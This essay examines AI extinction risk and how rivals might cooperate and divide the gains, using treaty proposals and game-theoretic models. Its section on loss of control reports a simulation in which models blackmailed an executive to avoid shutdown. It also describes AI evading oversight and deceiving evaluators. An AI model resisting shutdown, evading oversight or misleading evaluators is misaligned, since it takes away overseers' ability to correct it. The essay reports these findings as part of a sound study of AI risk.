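# Whether humanity can jointly avert existential risk from AI, and how the gains would be divided

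## The common danger and the disputed prize

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the concern in the early days of computing, and governments took it up at an international summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. If the danger is real, every state and every company shares it, since nobody would profit from human extinction. By contrast, whoever builds advanced AI safely may be able to keep most of the rewards, which could include great wealth, military superiority and lasting political power. Rivals therefore have to settle whether they can cooperate to avoid disaster and how to divide the gains if they succeed. People disagree about which question has to be settled first.

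### What could go wrong

Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from physics to military planning to persuasion. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), so the government's term now covers even fairly simple software. Researchers still use the word only for something nobody has built. The leading AI companies are moving towards it. Their stated goal, according to *The Problem* (2024), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, is AI general enough to do anything a human can do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares the result to a new country of 50 million geniuses appearing in 2027, each able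 to act ten times as fast as other people. Even if the country showed no hostility, Amodei contends, security agencies would probably regard it as the gravest threat in a century. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, repeats the comparison in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. This is hard because developers do not write a modern system's goals down directly. They train it on examples and feedback, and its behavior results from that training. The philosopher Brian Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, imagines a chatbot that is rewarded whenever a sensor detects that the user feels happier. It drifts into flattering people and telling them what they already believe, because the training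 rewards both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that produced small versions of the problem. In one, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, said in an interview (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*) that he "really [doesn't] know" whether anyone will solve alignment before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society.

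Loss of control is the first of the two main routes to an existential catastrophe. In this scenario, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and people have no practical way to regain it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires a system that can evade oversight and resist countermeasures, tends to use those abilities, and has been deployed where it can do damage. The system doesn't have to be malicious. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without a shutdown, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal could have reason to take the resources and prevent the shutdown. Anthropic has seen something like this in a simulation. A model acting as a company's email agent found that an executive planned to switch it off and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. In the same scenario, most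 other leading models resorted to blackmail most of the time. The test was contrived, and blackmail is far less harmful than extinction. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities for a real loss of control, though they also noted that the length of task an AI agent could complete alone had been doubling about every seven months. People could also cause a loss of control on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems among the ways it could happen.

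The other route is catastrophic misuse, in which an AI helps its user do something terrible. The standard example is an engineered pandemic. Natural diseases that kill their hosts too quickly spread less, but a designer might get around that trade-off. Terrorists have tried biological weapons with little success. The Australian Treasury lecture cites a count of 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019 that killed nine people in total, and Leigh concludes that the attackers lacked the ability to do more. AI may be weakening that constraint. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, although Bengio and colleagues add that novices may still be unable to obtain the materials or carry out the procedures. Misuse could also be existential without killing everyone. If a small group used AI to set up a permanent worldwide dictatorship, humanity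 would survive but lose most of its prospects. Alignment in the narrow sense of making AI obey its user doesn't protect against any of this, because a perfectly obedient system would help with the misuse.

Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. The best survey that Leigh found, by Grace and colleagues, asked 2,778 published AI researchers about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave more than 10%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% in September 2026. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, while other experts find the scenario implausible.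 These are opinions about an event with no precedent, so the survey is better evidence of how many specialists take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

### A public good and a private prize

In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as street lighting. Avoiding extinction is about as pure an example as there could be, because if the United States pays to make AI safe, it can't limit the benefit to Americans.

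That creates a temptation to let somebody else pay. Suppose a safety measure would cost one country $100 billion and would be worth $300 billion to the world, with a quarter of that benefit falling to the country itself. It would get back $75 billion for its $100 billion, so it declines, and the world forgoes a net gain of $200 billion. In the notation of the Australian Treasury lecture, where M is the effort put into reducing the risk,

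MSB(M) > MPB(M),

that is, the marginal benefit to society exceeds the marginal benefit to whoever makes the effort. When every party reasons like this, all of them can end up worse off than if all had paid. This is a collective action problem: a situation in which what is sensible for each party separately is bad for the parties together. With AI the price is often time as well as money. A company that spends six months on extra tests may lose customers to one that does not.

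Extinction risk differs somewhat from an ordinary commons problem such as overfishing, in which the one boat that holds back loses. A contributor to *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone who puts in far more than a fair share to prevent extinction, and succeeds, still comes out far ahead because they survive. Leigh reports a calculation by the economist Jones in which spending more than 8% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even for people who care only about themselves. If so, a big country might fund a great deal of safety research without waiting for others.

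A rich country can fund safety research that others can copy, but it cannot make a rival slow down merely by slowing down itself. *International cooperation as a tool to reduce two x-risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI safety may be a "weakest-link" public good, meaning that the least careful party sets the level of protection for everybody. If one reckless developer can build a superintelligence that escapes control, the caution of the others does little to protect anyone.

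The gains from AI are different because whoever has them can keep them from others. A company can charge for its model or refuse to sell it, and an army can keep a better weapon to itself. Some benefits still spread. A drug that AI helps to discover may eventually reach patients everywhere, and at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by late 2025. But use was uneven. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population used AI in some countries, while probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Using a product also does not give people a share of the profits, let alone a say over the system.

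Control may be the easiest gain to keep. Rulers have always needed other people, including soldiers who can refuse orders and officials who can stall. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, leaving humans with little to bargain with. It adds that AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead decisive. Bengio's warning that the few people in charge of superhuman AI would hold "a level of power never before seen in human history" appears in the Journal of Democracy's *AI's High-Stakes Risks for Democracy*. These forecasts depend on the AI obeying its operators, which *Extreme power concentration* assumes but admits would be hard to achieve. So the largest version of the prize is available only to someone who has avoided losing control of AI, and solving alignment would make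 the contest over who gives the orders more serious.

### The parties

The two states that matter most, the United States and China, are far from equal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's total is harder to measure because of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may make up roughly a third of it. The gap in revenue is similar, with China's six leading AI firms together earning about a tenth of the AI revenue of two American firms, OpenAI and Anthropic.

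Frontier developers are the firms or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual American examples. Their interests may not match those of any government, and they depend on companies that can afford the hardware. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024.

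Other states have much less. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in high-performance computing but now play marginal roles in AI, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. Taiwan has no frontier developer, but it still matters a great deal because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

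Hardware is an imperfect guide to capability. The same Stanford report describes a small model that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A country with a seventh of America's chips may trail by much less in what its AI can do. But it will still have fewer chips to run its systems on, and it will find it harder to turn those systems into income or military strength.

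Then there are the billions of people who take no part. They do not build frontier AI, own shares in the firms or sit in the negotiations, and they would die with everyone else. People not yet born are in a still weaker position. As Leigh observes, they cannot vote, bargain or sue, although extinction would cost them any life at all. (Whether someone who never exists can lose anything is an old dispute among philosophers.)

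### Three questions and four views

People arguing about AI often conflate three questions: whether to build superintelligence, who controls it, and who receives the gains. Answering one leaves much of the others open. Senator Bernie Sanders's December 2026 call for Congress to ban superintelligence addressed only the first question. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a possible "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. They consider this too dangerous and prefer an internationally coordinated halt. A US National Project would settle the first two questions, but the government could still either pay a dividend to every person on Earth or keep all the gains. Similarly, an international body might run the only superintelligence while the profits went to the investors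 who had funded it.

The distinction also helps sort out what people fear. Franzen, a technology journalist, worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. This worry is mostly about who controls AI, so a treaty designed only to stop machines from escaping control might do little to address it.

There are four views on how averting the common danger relates to dividing the gains. The survival-first view is that states and firms should agree on preventing extinction before they divide any gains, and keep the two issues separate, much as people would defuse a bomb in their building before arguing over who owns the building. The shares-first view is that they must promise some division in advance, because cooperation will otherwise fail or be unfair. The leading-coalition view is that a group of states or firms with a technological lead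 should make AI safe and then extend the benefits to everyone else. The fourth view is that the danger is not common to everyone, either because AI is unlikely to kill everyone or because different people face very different risks from it.

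## The case for securing survival before dividing the gains

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put the survival-first view bluntly in *Aligned to whom?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who worry about alignment often hear the question in the title: if AI should have human values, which humans' values should it have? Yudkowsky and Soares think the question is hard and should wait. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

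1. If a superintelligence kills everyone, everyone loses, whatever share of the gains they expected.
2. Nobody can yet give a superintelligence a chosen goal, so whoever builds one will not own a prize.
3. Disputes over shares delay agreement, and they encourage racing because they make superintelligence look like a prize.
4. Governments should therefore decide whether to rush ahead with superintelligence first, and leave the question of what to do with a safe one for later.

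Everyone would clearly lose from extinction, but existential risk also includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which the dictator would presumably count as a win. The argument that everyone loses therefore applies to an AI that escapes control and kills everyone, but not to every existential risk.

The case depends mainly on the claim that nobody can direct a superintelligence toward chosen goals. If MIRI's researchers are right to expect extinction from one built with anything like the methods of 2025, superintelligence is "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". Yudkowsky and Soares write that the superintelligence would control the planet and its builder would not control the superintelligence.

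A government that expects the first builder of superintelligence to decide humanity's future has a reason to race, even if the expectation is false. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore regard talk of who should use superintelligence, and how, as a trap. They advise anyone who must discuss it to avoid ideas that suggest the winner takes all. Their own favorite answer is coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, aiming the AI at what all living humans would want if they knew more), but they mention it mainly to reassure readers that an answer may exist. They would think it foolish to let a debate about it delay a ban.

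Their rule for negotiators is that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity." If a treaty to halt superintelligence also creates a fund for poor countries, a government that would accept the halt but dislikes the fund has a reason to reject the treaty. But negotiators also add provisions to win over parties that would otherwise refuse, so the rule works only if fear of death alone persuades enough countries to join. MIRI has proposed a treaty text for a halt.

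Yudkowsky and Soares are wary even of leading with other dangers of AI. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, another page of the supplement, they accept that overlap with issues such as job loss and bioterrorism could win some support. But they doubt the world will stumble into an adequate response to superintelligence without addressing it directly, and they think there may not be time to work up to it slowly.

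One can accept much of this without sharing MIRI's near-certainty of disaster. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that basic debates about AI's future and safety will probably stay open until it is too late to change course, so people have to act anyway and should not divert urgent talks into "thorny disputes". Irving mostly discusses disagreements about the technology, but a dispute over who deserves what share of the future seems at least as hard to settle in time.

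### Rivals and a common invader

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the view that survival comes first sympathetically in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), drawing on the television series *Game of Thrones*. An army of undead white walkers marches on a realm whose noble families are fighting over the throne, and Queen Cersei holds back from the common defense so that her own family will end up in power. Carlsmith says that if the invasion is real, behaving like Cersei is indefensible. He also grants that "aligned with whom?" is a "potentially divisive and race-spurring frame", and that the answer won't matter if everybody dies. Yudkowsky's side compares such infighting to monkeys fighting over a poisoned banana.

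Carlsmith cautions, though, that casting AIs as the white walkers assumes they are invaders, which is much of what people disagree about. He also sees a problem in Yudkowsky's own reasoning. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a very powerful agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal could produce a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. One of his examples is a future in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever, but Carlsmith has friends who would be fine with that. If small differences in values ruin everything once someone optimizes hard enough, a human rival in command of a superintelligence might be nearly as bad as a misaligned machine. Anyone who believes this has much less reason to put survival ahead of control.

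Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would do far better than a "paperclipper", the stock example of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, and would be less likely to kill everyone. This supports the survival-first view, because losing to a human rival would then be much better than losing to a machine. But Carlsmith also observes that people have never lived together by having identical values. They rely on checks and balances, so that nobody has to find out what their neighbors would do with unlimited power. The alignment problem then becomes partly a problem about the balance of power, and power is one of the things the rivals want to divide.

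### The bomb in the room

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, used an earlier version of the bomb analogy in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage that Chace quotes, Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He says the sensible thing would be to put it down gently, back out of the room and find an adult, but humanity has no adult to turn to.

Suppose several people who share a building are arguing over who owns which floor when they notice a bomb on the table. They should defuse the bomb first, because the floors are no use to them if they die, and arguing leaves less time to prevent the explosion. A less obvious reason is that defusing the bomb doesn't affect who owns the building, so they can resume the dispute afterwards where they left off. AI differs from this story in several ways, some of which weaken the argument more than others.

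The companies that would need to help avert the risk are also creating it. In one respect that makes things easier, because they could just stop. But the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies kept building it. In September 2026 a departing Anthropic employee accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites, suggests a reason in TIME's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). Whether Meta beats Microsoft hardly matters to most people, but it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. They would give up something by stopping that other people wouldn't, so they may well want compensation, which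 would reopen the argument over how to divide the gains.

Halting AI differs from disarming a bomb because a safe superintelligence might cure diseases and make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones once asked what risk of killing everyone would be acceptable if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. Jones (2025) summarizes that work in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and calls it surprising that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Someone who will die of cancer in five years has a selfish reason to want superintelligence built now. A defender of the survival-first view can reply that a halt only postpones these benefits, although wolajacy (2026) predicts in a forum post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, that investment would collapse and be hard to restart. Even if the benefits are only postponed,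 some people alive now would miss them.

Grace's own analogy represents the treasure better. A crowd stands on thin ice, with abundant riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person thinks a sprint might break the ice and drown them all, but reasons that it would be better to sprint first, since Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful. Grace contrasts this with a classic arms race, in which a side that stops building weapons loses to the side that continues. With AI, the winner might be the AI itself, so a side can lose by rushing.

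People crossing the ice only have to slow down on their way to the riches, which is easier to ask of them than walking away from a box of treasure. The analogy's weakness is that it assumes there is plenty for everyone on the far shore. If the first person across could fence off the riches, the others would have good reason to worry about falling behind, however thin the ice. Grace recognizes this and lists, among the factors that would change the game, whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster.

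People also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Irving thinks the odds are about even. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, admits to not knowing how worried to be, but still joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety. Gowers points out that cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is a good reason to do research, which costs little compared with the stakes. It's less clear that it would persuade a doubter to accept a halt. People can agree to a precaution without agreeing on the odds when they lose little by taking it, but they will be more reluctant to halt AI if they think it will probably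 bring large gains.

The strongest objection to securing survival first is that whoever averts the risk may gain control over everyone else. If one state solves alignment, it then has a superintelligence that obeys it. Halting AI development avoids that outcome, but someone has to enforce the halt. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) discusses Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that technology will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. If the hypothesis is true, survival may require far more surveillance and enforcement than exist today, and the people in charge of them would gain power over everyone else. An agreement on survival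 would then settle part of the dispute over control, even if the negotiators didn't intend it to. How much it settled would depend on its design. Inspectors who answer to several rival states would shift the balance of power less than a single state that polices the rest.

### When a smaller share is worth having

Survival need not outrank every share of the gains, although the bomb story makes it seem that it must. Suppose a state values the future in proportion to its share of it, so that a plan's value is the chance of survival multiplied by the share. A cooperative deal that gives the state half the future with a 95% chance of survival is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Racing to take nine tenths with a 50% chance of survival is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the deal is better. But if the chance of surviving the race rises to 60%, racing is worth 0.54 and becomes the better choice. The two plans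 are equal in value when that chance is about 53%.

| Plan | Value proportional to share | Value proportional to square root of share |
|---|---|---|
| Half the future, 95% survival | 0.475 | 0.672 |
| Nine tenths, 50% survival | 0.450 | 0.474 |
| Nine tenths, 60% survival | 0.540 | 0.569 |

This is awkward for the survival-first view, since the state still prefers to race despite a 40% chance of killing everybody. But the example favors racing by assuming that the racer wins. Suppose instead that the winner takes nine tenths of the future and the loser gets one tenth. Two evenly matched rivals would each expect half the future from a race, the same share the deal offers, but they would be much less likely to survive to enjoy it. At 60% survival, the race is worth only 0.30 to each of them. A leader would need about an 86% chance of winning for racing to beat the deal.

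In the right-hand column, twice the share is no longer twice as good. Value rises with the square root of the share, and the deal is better than racing unless the chance of surviving the race is above about 71%. The square root is only an illustration, but something like it is plausible for people who mainly want long and comfortable lives for themselves and their children, which a small fraction of the future's wealth could provide. It is less plausible for a government that thinks a future under its rival would be worthless. For a government that considers such a future worse than extinction, no chance of survival, however high, would make up for too small a share.

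Jones asks how much a society should spend on reducing existential risk from AI if its members care only about their own lives. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3%.

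That would be the answer if money could remove the whole risk. Jones assumes instead that it removes part of it, with diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α measures how effective the spending is. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of several years. Jones picks a baseline value for each assumption, then runs 10 million simulations that draw most of the values from wide ranges.

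| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

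At the baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across the simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1%, the figure that Leigh cites. In 33.1% of the simulations it is best to spend nothing, usually because the risk is tiny or because money does little to reduce it, while in 65.1% it is best to spend at least 1% of GDP. When Jones lets the initial risk range up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. If the society also cares about a future population the size of today's, the baseline figure rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

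The model's estimates of how well safety spending works are its weakest, because nobody knows how much a year's GDP would reduce extinction risk. Even so, the model supports an important part of the survival-first argument. Its baseline value of life includes no benefits from AI, so people have reason to pay a great deal for safety even without a promised share of those benefits. The model can't show that rivals would pay, because Jones models a society that decides as one person and bears the whole cost of its choice. He also takes the development of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on safety, so the model does not apply directly to a state that could win a larger share of the gains by refusing to slow down.

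### If alignment becomes feasible

The main objection to the survival-first argument is that it gets weaker as alignment gets easier. If developers learn to aim a superintelligence, owning one becomes valuable, and the chance of surviving a race in the arithmetic above rises. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. At those odds, a guaranteed nine tenths of the future if humanity survives would be worth between 0.83 and 0.86, compared with 0.5 for half the future with no risk.

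There is real evidence for optimism about alignment. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes tests in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it is about to be shut down, and a third model judges the result. He finds that Anthropic's models improved a great deal on these tests between May and November 2025. Misbehavior of the kind seen in the company's blackmail simulation fell to practically zero after fairly simple changes to training. Leike calls the tests very imperfect, and models sometimes notice that they are being tested, although he thinks this explains little of the improvement. His colleague Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also considers most current models "pretty well aligned".

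Neither Leike nor Irving thinks the alignment problem is solved. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Many current methods will no longer work the same way once they can't. His plan is to build an AI that is as good as humans at alignment research and trustworthy enough to work out how to align its successors. A commenter on his post objected that human scientists catch one another's errors because they make different ones, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same subtle mistake. In an interview that Reed summarizes, Irving says that the companies' plans could work, but that all the evidence for them comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) adds that models have become more aligned as they have become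 more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Alignment also takes effort, even if it is feasible. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has written that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", Transformer reports. He estimates that it could come down to 7% with heavy investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. The risk may therefore be low enough to make racing attractive only if the world has agreed not to race. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't produce it without regulation.

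An aligned AI can still endanger everyone, depending on whose orders it follows. Leike says it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Anthropic's model Claude that was just as capable. Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, so some alignment work may bring catastrophe closer by speeding up progress. The case for joint action therefore remains even after alignment improves, but the parties would then have to agree on who may use such systems and for what, which is much closer to a dispute over control than a simple ban is.

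Yudkowsky and Soares need governments to see building superintelligence as suicidal, and every encouraging test result makes that harder to believe. A government could start racing as soon as it thinks its own engineers have probably solved alignment, which could be years before they have.

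## The case for agreeing on shares first

The survival-first view relies on fear of extinction to get states to negotiate. That fear may not persuade a government that doubts the danger, or one that expects a rival to be stronger after the halt. People who want to settle shares first make two separate arguments. The first is that a promised share gives states a reason to join. The second is that agreeing on shares insures each state against losing the race, which rivals should want while none of them knows who will win.

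### Paying states to join

Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) makes the case for the US government trading some of what advanced AI produces for commitments from other countries. Most earlier writing on benefit sharing (deliberately transferring AI resources, access or money to countries that would not get them by default) was about welfare and equality. Justen supports sharing for those reasons too, but is more interested in trades.

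One use of the trades is to recruit members for a coalition on safe AI. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Justen draws on, a group of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The coalition would compensate its members for the burden of regulation. For example, an ally might get monitored access to private American models in exchange for taking steps at home to stop weaponized AI from spreading.

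The second use is to protect the American lead, so that the leading project can slow down for safety work. A competitor might receive AI models that are useful mainly for defense, and in return it would stop certain high-risk projects and not steal the weights of American models (the learned numbers that make a model work). Taiwan might receive money and more military protection, and the United States would get a secure supply of chips and tighter export controls against its competitors. This is close to the leading-coalition view, except that the leader starts providing benefits to others before it has won.

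How much a state will want in return depends on what it has to give up. Justen distinguishes benefit sharing, which roughly preserves the balance of power, from power sharing, which changes it. Suppose Washington wants China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. Money might not be enough, because the United States could later break the deal, keep the technology and leave China with little to show for stopping. China might even think it safer to attack American data centers first. Washington might therefore have to offer some real control, such as a say in how and when its most advanced systems are used, even though control is what a leader would least like to give away.

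Justen cites as a precedent the Marshall Plan, the American aid program that helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War and gained the United States stronger allies and new markets. Although the plan is a good precedent for paying friends, it is a poor one for paying rivals, because the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on it in 1947 and kept its satellite states out too.

Other proposals offer a wider range of incentives. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty under which developers could train models above a certain size only with strict oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause work that was too risky. They expect fear of the risks to be the main reason for signing, but their review of earlier proposals found three further incentives:

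- A joint international laboratory would pool money and talent. In some versions only this laboratory could build models above a certain size, so joining would be the one legal way to take part in the most advanced work.
- Benefit sharing would attract states that are behind. It may also suit states that are ahead, if they want a larger share of the world market.
- Members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that an international body had not certified as meeting its standards.

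There is some evidence for the trade incentive. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included means of enforcement. If the United States and China both joined, few other countries could manage outside the treaty. But the restrictions would do much less to bring in those two countries, because they have the products that everyone else wants to buy. A survival-first treaty could also use the restrictions, since negotiators can threaten them without agreeing on how to divide anything.

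A state that is ahead may need paying as well. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on devices that would let countries check how others use their AI chips, model two powers choosing between an equal treaty and a race. They set the value of the treaty at 1, and the value of losing the race or of a catastrophe at 0. For a state with a chance p of winning, racing is then worth

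W × (1 − d) × p,

where W is the value of winning and d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, a state should race only if its chance of winning is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie add that even an 80% favorite might join, given plausible values. It would not at the values just mentioned, because racing would be worth 1.08, but it would if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17%.

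If the leader still refuses, the state that is behind can offer it concessions. In Justen's examples, the stronger party makes the concessions, because the United States wants others to stop while it carries on. Here the leader has to stop too, and it has more to lose by stopping. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that correcting it could make racing somewhat more tempting.

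### Insurance while nobody knows who will win

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that AI creates a partial veil of this kind. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, although some places are more likely than others. Most people also get less out of each extra dollar as they become richer. So before the winner is known, most parties would be better off with a scheme that moves some of the winner's gains to the losers, much as homeowners are better off with fire insurance.

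Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power. Most people would rather be certain of running their own life than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running nobody's, not even their own.

Suppose two evenly matched rivals are racing for gains of 100. The winner will get 99 and the loser 1. Suppose also that each values an amount by its logarithm, so that going from 1 to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 100. The value of the race to each rival is

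½ ln 99 + ½ ln 1 ≈ 2.30,

which is also the logarithm of about 10. A guaranteed 10 would therefore be as good as the race. Both rivals would much prefer a guaranteed 50, even though 50 is also what the race pays on average.

Now suppose that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. It values the race at 0.9 × ln 99 ≈ 4.14, which is as good as a guaranteed 62.5, so it refuses an even split. Its rival values the race at only 1.6 and would happily take much less than half. They can still make a deal, but the room for one shrinks as the leader pulls ahead:

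| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the rival will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 70% | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| 90% | 62.5 | 1.6 | 36 |
| 99% | 94.6 | 1.0 | 4 |

The leader starts to refuse an even split when its chance of winning passes about 85%. A deal is harder still to reach if the rivals disagree about the odds. If each believes it has a 90% chance, together they demand 125% of the gains, so no deal is possible even if neither is ahead.

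These figures depend heavily on how cautious the parties are. The logarithm corresponds to a value of 1 on a standard index of risk aversion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that most people score above 1, and that US government guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, even the 90% favorite would value the race at only about 34, so it would accept an even split. But a government that values every unit of the gains equally would value the coin flip at the full 50 and have no use for insurance. People's feelings about their own incomes are also a weak guide to their leaders' views on military supremacy.

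MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a reason for ambitious governments to settle for less. If cooperation is what allows the world to reach great abundance safely, a smaller fraction of that abundance could be more than a state could expect to get by fighting for a larger one. The example above misses this because it fixes the total at 100 whether or not the parties cooperate. It also leaves out extinction, which would make racing less attractive to both sides and so leave them more room for a deal. (Extinction can't simply go into the formula as a payoff of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the parties would refuse any race with even the tiniest chance of killing them.)

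Agreeing on shares first works best as insurance among parties that each have some chance of winning. A country with no frontier developer and no important supplier has almost no chance, so the contenders gain nothing by including it in their scheme. Bostrom and colleagues would include it anyway for reasons of fairness, arguing that everyone exposed to the danger is owed some of the benefit.

The argument also gets weaker with time. The United States already has most of the world's AI computing power. It could still lose, but its lead may be enough to make American officials question whether they need to insure against losing. The best time to sign is before anyone is confident of winning, but the agreement then has to hold until someone wins and would rather not share the gains.

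### Whether haggling would take too long

Both arguments run into the warning in *Aligned to whom?* that disputes over shares cost time and make superintelligence look like a prize.

Discussing the prizes probably adds little to the temptation to race, because governments can already see that advanced AI might bring wealth and power. If they believed a promise to split the gains evenly, they would have less reason to race, since the runner-up would get 50 instead of 1. An even split also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's own advice to avoid winner-takes-all proposals. The promise would still do harm if it convinced a government that superintelligence was safe to own.

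The objection that agreeing on shares first would cause delay is harder to answer. Part of the answer is that negotiators would have plenty to argue about even if a treaty didn't mention the gains. In MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with significant power, or with leverage over AI development, may join later. India or France might reasonably ask for a seat, and so a share of control, before letting two other countries run the agreement.

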